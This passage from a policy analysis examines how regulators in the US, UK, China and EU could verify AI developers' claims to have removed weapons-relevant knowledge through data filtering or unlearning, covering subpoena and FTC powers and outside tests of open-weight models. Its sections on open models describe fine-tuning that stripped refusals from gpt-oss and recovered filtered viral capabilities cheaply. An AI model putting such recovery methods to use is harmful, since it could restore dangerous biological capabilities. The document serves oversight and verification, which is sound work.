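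New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas when investigating deceptive business practices, and the state's procedural rules let a subpoena demand "books, papers and other things". Illinois's consumer-fraud law lets the attorney general examine "merchandise", which it defines to include intangibles and services, and impound records or samples with a court's permission. Impoundment is unusually helpful for verification because it might preserve a checkpoint that the developer was about to delete. The Illinois powers require a suspected breach of the consumer-fraud law, though, and a developer's claim to regulators that it removed a weapons capability may not have deceived any consumer.

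As worded, these powers can reach model weights as well as documents. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce a demand for weights. The developer would object that a state office can't keep them secure, and that the state could check the claim with less risk by using evaluation records. A subpoena also obtains only what already exists, so a state can't easily use one to make a developer train a model or run a test.

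A lawsuit gives the state more access, because California's rules for civil cases let one side inspect, copy, *test* or sample the other's documents and electronically stored information. New York's rules also mention testing. A judge could order a recovery test on the developer's premises under a confidentiality order, with terms much like those in the sample access decision. The state would therefore do best to subpoena the filter logs and past recovery tests first, sue if they contradict the claim, and request the weights during the case. It could skip that request for Model F, whose weights are public.

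Before acting, an attorney general has to learn that something is wrong, perhaps from a university's result or an employee. SB 53 and the Illinois law forbid frontier developers to punish staff responsible for managing critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the relevant act to the attorney general. An engineer who only maintained the data filter may not fall into that group, although general whistleblower law may still protect them. The developer has no duty to report the university's finding, because a laboratory recovery test that harmed nobody doesn't count as a critical safety incident.

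### Publications and disputes so far

Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The law lets developers put the required summaries in a system card or model card. As a result, much of what they publish under it looks like what they already published voluntarily.

The summaries are due by the day of deployment, so the date of publication can matter as much as the content. Meta's safety report on Muse Spark is dated 20 days after the model's release. If Meta trained the model above the 10^26 threshold, its compliance would depend on what it published on launch day. The two announcements discussed at the start contain far less than the report.

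The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the best-known complaint under SB 53 in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company treated as having high hacking capability, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows a promising way to enforce removal claims. If a developer promises in its framework to run a fine-tuning test before relying on filtering, the state can punish it for skipping the test without proving that the model is dangerous, though developers may respond by promising less.

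xAI is challenging AB 2013 in court. It sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, so xAI had to comply in the meantime, but the ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. The trade-secret argument is stronger against AB 2013 than it would be against SB 53 because AB 2013 has no redaction clause.

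### Whether federal law will override the states

By December 2026, federal pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law, had not removed any of these six laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by a federal agency, none of them a statute. The order, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. The department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled.

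Congress is the more serious threat to the state laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium by 99 to 1 in July 2025, but a House draft proposed a three-year one in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by a Republican and a Democrat, would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, though the word "new" leaves room to argue that existing laws would survive.

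On 19 November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would replace this ban with a federal minimum, so states could keep more protective laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text has not appeared. The Illinois audit would then probably survive unless the federal law contained a stronger one. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, still wants a single national standard, while Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

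Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster than Congress. Any federal bill would also need Donald Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If the FRONTIER Act passes, AB 2013 looks safest from it, because documenting training data falls outside the bill's three subjects unless a court reads "risk transparency" broadly.

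## Using general investigative powers in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

Outside the EU, no law in force clearly lets an authority require a developer to provide access to its model for a recovery test. But governments have older powers over advertising, personal data and online content, and China has rules for public chatbots. Some of these give authorities more access to a developer's records than the AI Act does. The table also includes one American bill that Congress has not passed.

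| Power | Can it reach documents? | Can it reach the model? | Can it order a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Federal Trade Commission, section 6(b) order | Written reports and answers | No | No |
| US: Federal Trade Commission, civil investigative demand | Yes, from the developer and others | Arguably, but nobody is known to have tried | The agency could arguably test what it obtains, but can't make the developer run a test |
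| US: congressional subpoena | Yes | In theory | No |
| US: Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (not law) | Yes, including training data | Yes, including weights | Yes, by the Department of Energy |
| UK: Information Commissioner | Yes, on the handling of personal data | Can watch personal data being processed | Can require an expert report on data protection |
| UK: Ofcom | Yes, on services under the Online Safety Act | Can watch the service's systems working | Yes, on online safety |
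| China: generative AI rules | Yes, including an account of training data and algorithms | Arguably, as "necessary" technical support | Yes, but the published standard mostly tests content and refusals |

### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection and competition law. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order a company to answer questions in writing, even for a general study with no suspected violation. A company that ignores such an order has 30 days after a notice of default before daily penalties begin (FTC, 2025). In January 2024, the FTC used section 6(b) to question OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies about their partnerships, giving them 45 days to reply. The FTC could use the same power to ask all leading developers what they filter out of their training data and how they check the result.

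The FTC cannot use Section 6(b) to investigate a deceptive claim, as EDRM's *Compliance With E-Discovery Demands In U.S. Non-Criminal Law Enforcement Investigations* points out. It needs a civil investigative demand, which under the U.S. Code can require documents, "tangible things", written answers under oath and oral testimony.

The FTC can send a demand to anyone who may hold relevant material, including the company that sold the training data or the laboratory that tested the model. Article 91 of the AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission question only the developer. The recipient of an FTC demand normally has up to 20 days to ask the FTC to change or withdraw it. If the recipient then refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

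The FTC has a reasonable argument that a demand can cover model weights. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), data stored in any electronic medium is documentary material if someone can obtain information from it. Rule 2.7(i) also lets the FTC require electronic media and other things for testing as well as copying, so it could ask for a checkpoint and fine-tune it. A developer would reply that the statute mentions producing things but not testing them, and that the FTC can't keep such a file secure. There is no public sign that the FTC has ever demanded a leading developer's weights.

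The FTC can't use a demand to make a developer run tests. The developer must swear that it has supplied everything in its possession or knowledge, so if it never ran a recovery test, it can truthfully say so and do nothing more. Under American advertising law, though, admitting that it ran no test may be enough for the developer to lose the case.

### The rule that claims need evidence

An advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before making it. If the advertisement refers to a particular kind of support, FTC policy requires the company to have it. The FTC therefore doesn't have to prove that a model still contains hazardous knowledge. It can argue that the developer lacked adequate evidence when it claimed to have removed that knowledge, and a recovery test that the model passes a month later would not make up for the missing evidence.

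The amount of evidence a developer needs to support a claim depends on factors that date back to an FTC case about Pfizer's sunburn treatment. Davis+Gilbert, a law firm, lists them as the type of claim and product, the benefits of a true claim, the consequences of a false one, how easy the evidence is to produce, and what experts consider reasonable. For unlearning claims, these factors suggest a demanding standard. A false claim could leave a weapons capability in place behind weakened safeguards, a short fine-tuning run is often enough to expose failed unlearning, and few researchers would now accept a multiple-choice score alone. For filtering claims, training an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data is so expensive that the FTC would probably have to accept a comparison with an open-weight model of similar ability.

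The FTC has already brought one case over the accuracy of an AI product. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as more than 98% accurate, but according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), testing found it was around 53% accurate on non-academic text. Workado also said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. The FTC was therefore checking a company's account of how it had trained a model, as it would have to do for a claim about filtering training data.

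Workado settled with the FTC and must keep the evidence behind its claims and describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim about a product. The order generally lasts 20 years. A developer under similar terms would have to publish its support for a claim that it had removed a capability, which none of the state laws requires. The order contains no fine, and the FTC can generally seek penalties only if the company later breaks the order.

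Removal claims are harder for the FTC to challenge than Workado's 98% accuracy claim. The FTC has to show that a claim was material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and a sentence in a technical report for specialists may not have influenced any customer. A launch announcement is easier to challenge. Meta told the public when it announced Muse Spark that data filtering helped to produce the model's refusals, so the FTC could ask what evidence Meta held for that claim on 8 April 2026. How much testing a company needs to support such a claim is also unsettled. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about both testing and training.

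### The FTC inquiry of 2026 and Congress

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. About two weeks later it sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI.

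The FTC has not published the demands. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, drawing on Axios, reports that they cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Nobody has reported a question about filtering or unlearning. Still, a data filter is a safeguard, and a case about unsupported claims needs both the marketing and the evidence behind it, so the FTC may already have asked for the documents it would need to investigate a capability-removal claim.

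The FTC reportedly also wants testimony from the companies' top executives and plans to send demands to other organisations. Under the statute, the testimony goes to an FTC investigator, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes the power as one to make the companies testify before Congress.

Congressional committees can issue their own subpoenas for documents and witnesses. A committee could in theory subpoena a checkpoint, but it has no laboratory to test one, and contempt proceedings for a refusal are slow. Senators have so far concentrated on the year's hacking incidents. At a subcommittee hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued that companies should pay for damage caused by recklessly designed products (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Democrats will run the committees from January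 2027 and could question developers about filtering without passing any law.

In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has to renew the Act periodically, so anyone hoping to use it again would first need to check that the relevant part is in force.

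### Bills that would open the model

The American bill closest to Article 92 is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the Department of Energy asked, developers would have to hand over the code, training data, weights and detailed information about training. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. That minimum is less than 2% of daily revenue for a developer earning $20 billion a year, so the ban on release is a stronger sanction than the minimum fine.

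For a removal claim, the bill would go further than the AI Act in one respect, because it names both the training data and the weights. The checkpoint from before unlearning would probably count too, if the developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Documents that a filter removed are less clearly covered, since the developer never trained the model on them. The request for "detailed information regarding the training" should still cover the filter itself. The bill requires the department to match real-world jailbreaking and doesn't mention fine-tuning, but testers who hold the weights could do both. The department has relevant experience through its National Nuclear Security Administration, which already works with Anthropic.

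The bill has not passed, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on "their AI bill". *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut". According to WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to win control of at least one chamber.

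They won both, but Trump could still veto a bill, and he has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in several areas but uncertainty about the scope and timing of any law.

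The FRONTIER Act, which threatens the state laws, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would have independent organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, assess developers' practices, and let the commerce secretary halt a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would need evidence of the danger before using this power, which would not extend to examining models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposes something closer to verification, a NIST-led process to test and verify models.

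### The United Kingdom

Britain has no statute for frontier models. It relies on existing regulators alongside UK AISI's voluntary agreements, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* explains. Parliament gave these regulators strong powers, but for other purposes.

The UK Information Commissioner enforces data protection law. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can demand information, enter a company's premises, inspect documents and equipment, and watch staff process personal data. A 2025 act added a power to require a report from an approved expert. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Training data contains many personal details, so the Commissioner can ask a developer what data it collected and how it filtered that data. But the Commissioner's job is limited to personal data and does not include checking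 whether the filter caught papers on virus transmission.

The Commissioner would have good grounds to test a developer's claim that it has made a model unlearn people's data after they asked for it to be erased. The Commissioner could ask an expert to check whether fine-tuning the model on other people's details brings the erased ones back, which would apply Deeb and Roger's method to privacy. There is no public record of such a test, but it would give a British regulator practice in recovery testing without any new law.

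The Online Safety Act 2023 expressly mentions tests. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, can require a company to generate information and to let Ofcom staff watch remotely as the company demonstrates or tests its systems and algorithms. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. A company that runs a chatbot with a search function might have to show Ofcom how the chatbot handles requests for terrorist material, but this would test the product rather than the knowledge in the underlying model.

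The Act also does not fully cover chatbots, because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other. When Ofcom investigated X in early 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, it acknowledged that it could not pursue images made in the standalone Grok service. Ministers then promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, so an official should check whether that change is in force.

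Parliament has come close to considering compulsory model testing. In 2024 the government promised to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *The upcoming King’s Speech*, 2026). Its planned bill would have required companies to submit models to UK AISI for testing. Ministers delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* (June 2025, in Romanian).

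No government bill had followed by autumn 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his own bill to ban artificial superintelligence, with a second reading scheduled for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill is unlikely to get much further without government backing. It would also restrict the "precursors" of such systems, the resources that could be used to build them (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). Neither the ban nor the restriction has much to do with a claim that virology knowledge has been removed from a model.

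On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The amendments concern reporting and reviewing serious incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

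### China

Of the three countries, China comes closest to imposing a general duty to explain a model to the state. Article 19 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, requires providers to cooperate with inspections. On request, they must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and their algorithms, and give the "necessary" technical and data support. An inspector could use this to ask about a hazardous-data filter. Whether necessary support includes a copy of the weights is open to interpretation, but few Chinese companies would want to dispute this with their regulator.

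The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that a developer has not released there. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so a foreign government is unlikely to see developers' answers.

Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set out what to test, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document's rules on training data are unusually precise. Reviewers must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. Keyword and classifier checks must cover at least a tenth of the data, with at least 98% acceptable.

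The Chinese standard sets a pass mark for training data, which neither the EU template nor any of the American state laws does, but the mark is far too loose for a weapons filter. A corpus of 10 billion documents could pass the automated check with 2% of them, or 200 million, unacceptable. The standard also defines unacceptable content mainly in terms of political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of personal rights.

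The tests of the finished model have a similar limitation. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. A model that contains the information needed to make a nerve agent but refuses to provide it would pass. The 2024 document tells providers to pay attention to the risk that people will use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but it includes no test for this risk.

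Employees of Chinese AI companies told journalists in 2024 that staff of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had tested their models directly by asking them batches of questions, many of them politically sensitive. No public account describes officials fine-tuning a model to see whether removed knowledge returns.

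## Testing openly released models without any legal power

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a checker can run a recovery test without a statute or an agreement. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is about 65 GB and runs on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. Its licence lets anyone modify it, so a checker can download it, fine-tune it and score it again.

Checkers who run an openly released model themselves avoid most of the ways hosted fine-tuning can mislead them. The developer never sees the test questions, so checkers can reuse them on the next model. Anyone can use a hash to confirm that they have the same checkpoint, so if a university reports that removed knowledge came back, a rival company or the developer can repeat the test on the identical file.

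The checker still needs engineers, computing power and good test questions. It also has to secure any model that regains a weapons capability, because uploading that model as proof would do the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the hazardous-data filter in little more than a sentence. OpenAI reused the filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Neither document gives the filter's threshold, its error rate or the amount it removed.

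Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They assumed an attacker with strong engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained it further on specialist biology material and on searching the web. They trained a separate version in hacking.

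They compared the biology version with a helpful-only form of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most tests another open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI concluded that release would add little risk. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune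 the other open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead and therefore the risk that its release would add.

The study is a serious attempt to measure how dangerous an attacker could make the model, and few developers had published anything like it. It provides much less evidence about whether the filter worked. The only such evidence is a comparison with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers had not halved the biology data. After the same training to stop refusing, the two models scored about the same on biology, so halving the data seems to have had no substantial effect.

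That comparison doesn't test the weapons filter. Wallace and colleagues don't say whether o4-mini's data went through the same filter, and o4-mini isn't otherwise identical to the open model. They acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might produce further gains, but don't report trying it. Outsiders can't try it because OpenAI hasn't identified the documents.

### What the outside reviewers could see

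Before release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to criticise its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. It added training material aimed at the model's weakest skill and built a new test from laboratory protocols that had never appeared online.

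METR's own account of the review shows that it was narrow (METR, 2025). OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and the transcripts it first received came from a fine-tuned o4-mini, not from gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR delete a reference to an earlier draft, though METR reports that its conclusions did not change.

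METR also asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. The reviewers could therefore judge how well OpenAI had fine-tuned the model, but not whether the scores supported its decision. None of METR's six urgent recommendations asked for a test of the filter.

### What outsiders found afterwards

The most informative later results come from a rival American developer, Reflection AI, which tested gpt-oss-120b alongside its own first open-weight model and 11 others (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). One test covered practical laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. SecureBio, which wrote the test, reports that the median expert scores below 31% on questions in their own field.

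gpt-oss therefore scored at least 17 points above that mark, even though OpenAI had filtered its training data and Reflection had not fine-tuned it. This doesn't refute OpenAI, which claimed to have filtered out hazardous material but not that the model knew nothing about pathogens. It does refute anyone who reads the model card as a capability-removal claim. Reflection had an interest in showing that its own model was no worse than others, but these were multiple-choice questions with fixed answers, which left little room for judgement in the scoring.

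Reflection's refusal results are slightly weaker evidence. gpt-oss refused 61.3% of the high-risk requests in the BioTIER test, the third-best result, but it was also one of three models used to determine what counted as a refusal.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a test, in the 16 months after gpt-oss's release, of whether the capabilities its filter was meant to remove can be recovered. Such a test is possible, at least against an open model of similar ability, but no one has a duty to run it.

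### What "filtering" meant in a 2026 release

Beam, which Reflection released in November 2026, shows why a checker should look at what a developer's "filtering" covers. Its technical report lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as one of two parts of its safety work, but the section on that filtering covers duplicates, personal data and sexual content. Reflection leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future models. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen test, as one might expect when the developer describes no weapons filter.

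Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because other open models offer similar help. Part of its evidence is a trial in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection says the result was not statistically significant.

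OpenAI used the same kind of comparison for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level. An official should therefore ask for a model's absolute score as well as how it compares with competitors.

### The test of Evo 2

The closest thing to a published refutation concerns Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the released model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) downloaded a version with seven billion weights, without asking anyone's permission, and tried to recover the missing ability.

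Their success depended on how closely related the viruses were. Within 50 steps of fine-tuning on some species, which took less than an hour on one chip, the model handled an unseen species of the same genus as well as it handled harmless DNA. It learned much more slowly across different genera, and in one case it did not improve significantly after 2,000 steps. On mutations, 2,000 steps raised the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the level of an unfiltered protein model. The team also found useful signals in the model's internal activations before any fine-tuning, so the filter had not kept out all the related knowledge.

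These results refute a claim that filtering reliably protects Evo 2 from modification. They don't show how much the filter had removed, since there is no otherwise identical unfiltered model to compare with Evo 2.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), a team that includes UK AISI staff, made the missing comparison for another kind of biological model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained pairs of protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model.

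That is far less encouraging than *Deep Ignorance*, but the data may explain the difference. Protein sequences are public and ready to use, unlike good training text on weapons. Maiwald and colleagues also tested prediction tasks, and they caution that nobody yet knows how scores on these tasks translate into an ability to cause harm.

### What the weights don't show

A checker can't determine from published weights which documents the developer removed, which hazardous papers the filter missed, or which harmless ones it discarded. A model's answers sometimes give a hint, for example when it can answer detailed questions about one virus but none about its relatives. But the developer keeps the filter's logs, and the public training summary rarely mentions them.

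Knowing how much data a developer removed is also a poor substitute for having an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. In one comparison by Maiwald and colleagues, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect. A checker would therefore learn very little about a filter's effect from a developer's announcement that it had discarded 5% of its data.

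*Deep Ignorance* came with a paired release of the unfiltered model, which has 6.9 billion weights, and versions trained under stronger and weaker filters. For several of these, its team also released the checkpoint saved after 500 billion tokens, before a final training stage in which they filtered the data again. Anyone can therefore check the reported gap between filtered and unfiltered models, see how it depends on the filter, and try a new attack on both. Maiwald and colleagues kept their weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code private because the results could help an attacker, so others have to repeat the training to check their figures.

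This problem would be worse for a leading developer. Publishing a highly capable model alongside a version trained without the filter would release the knowledge that the filter was meant to keep out, so releasing both is safe only when even the unfiltered version is too weak to be dangerous.

### What release costs

OpenAI's model card states that the company can't revoke access or add safeguards once the weights are out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can take down versions modified for harmful purposes. They can't delete private copies, however. If a recovery test succeeds a month after release, the finding helps officials prepare and gives the next developer a warning, but it doesn't protect anyone from the model already released.

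A model's passing test result may also stop being valid as computing gets cheaper and fine-tuning methods improve, or if someone publishes better training text. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as uniquely durable because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned, though someone with the right data can still teach it.

The cost of doing so is disputed. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter takes roughly the 10,000 training steps that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. They put the cost at under $100 if suitable text is available. They also read the reported 17 hours on two chips as covering four runs, which would mean about 10 chip-hours per run. If they are right, the computing budget in the sample access decision for Model M is more than three times what the test needs.

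Researchers broadly agree on how to test before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider malicious fine-tuning. It adds that the kinds of capability for which filtering works are not yet understood. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists evaluation under realistic tampering among the field's unsolved problems, so a developer can't simply claim to have followed a standard method.

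### Staged release and small replicas

Two alternatives keep some of the benefits of open testing at less risk. The developer can stage the release, giving the weights to auditors first and then to progressively larger groups. Or it can publish a small research replica of the product, trained with the same filter, along with a matching model trained without it.

| Option | What outsiders can establish | What stays unknown | If the test brings the knowledge back |
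|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered weights only | Whether the knowledge returns, at any budget they can afford | How far the capability fell | The model is already in circulation |
| Weights with an unfiltered twin | Also how far it fell | Which documents the filter missed | Both models are in circulation, one with the full capability |
| Staged release | Chosen testers can establish all of this, if they also get the twin | Whatever the testers may not publish | The developer can stop before the next stage |
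| Small replica with its twin | Whether the filtering method works at that size | Whether it worked on the product | Little harm, and a reason to recheck the product |

Staged release suits a removal claim well because testers can find flaws while the developer can still act on them. But it brings back the problems of testing by agreement, and each new group given access makes a leak more likely. According to METR, its gpt-oss review covered documents and transcripts and it did not receive the weights, so the review was not a staged release in this sense.

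A replica is safer but harder to interpret, because the result depends on model size. In the protein study, the smallest filtered models regained the capability with less than 0.04 exaFLOPs of compute (an exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations), while the largest needed between 14 and 24. A test on the small models would have understated the compute needed to undo the filter at least 350-fold. Missed documents may matter more in larger models, in which case a test on small models would overstate it. A developer should therefore publish replicas in several sizes, so outsiders can see the trend, and use its logs to show that the product's data went through the same filter.

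For a highly capable model, it is probably best to publish the replicas first, then let auditors test the real model and its twin in private, and only then release the filtered weights.

### The AI Act's open-source exemptions

The AI Act imposes fewer duties on developers who release their models openly. Article 53(2) exempts them from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office and information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, some models described as "open" don't qualify because their licences forbid commercial use or restrict use by companies with more than a set number of users. The same conditions apply to the exemption from appointing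 an EU representative.

The developer of an exempt model must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, but neither duty requires disclosing much about a hazardous-data filter. The Commission therefore can't use the Annex XI documentation to learn the filter's design, and any request for "additional information" has to relate to the remaining duties. The Commission can download the weights, as anyone can.

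All of these exemptions end if the model has systemic risk, and the developer then owes everything that the upper tier requires.

gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the 10^25 training operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. OpenAI reports 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume for those chips, about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, that comes to

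2,100,000 × 3,600 × 3.3 × 10^14 = 2.5 × 10^24,

a quarter of the threshold. Its Apache 2.0 licence is a standard open-source one, although OpenAI attaches a separate usage policy. Unless that policy or a designation changes its status, OpenAI owes the AI Office no technical documentation on the filter it described in the model card.

Beam is a closer case. A common estimate of six operations per active weight per token gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, for pretraining. Reflection then trained the model on about 10,500 newer chips for four weeks. If those chips averaged the same speed as the H100s above, they added 8.4 × 10^24, which would put the total just over the threshold. They may have averaged less, because this kind of training leaves chips idle some of the time. An official who wants Reflection's filtering records should first ask the company for its own count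 of training operations, since that count determines whether Reflection must have the full documentation on file.
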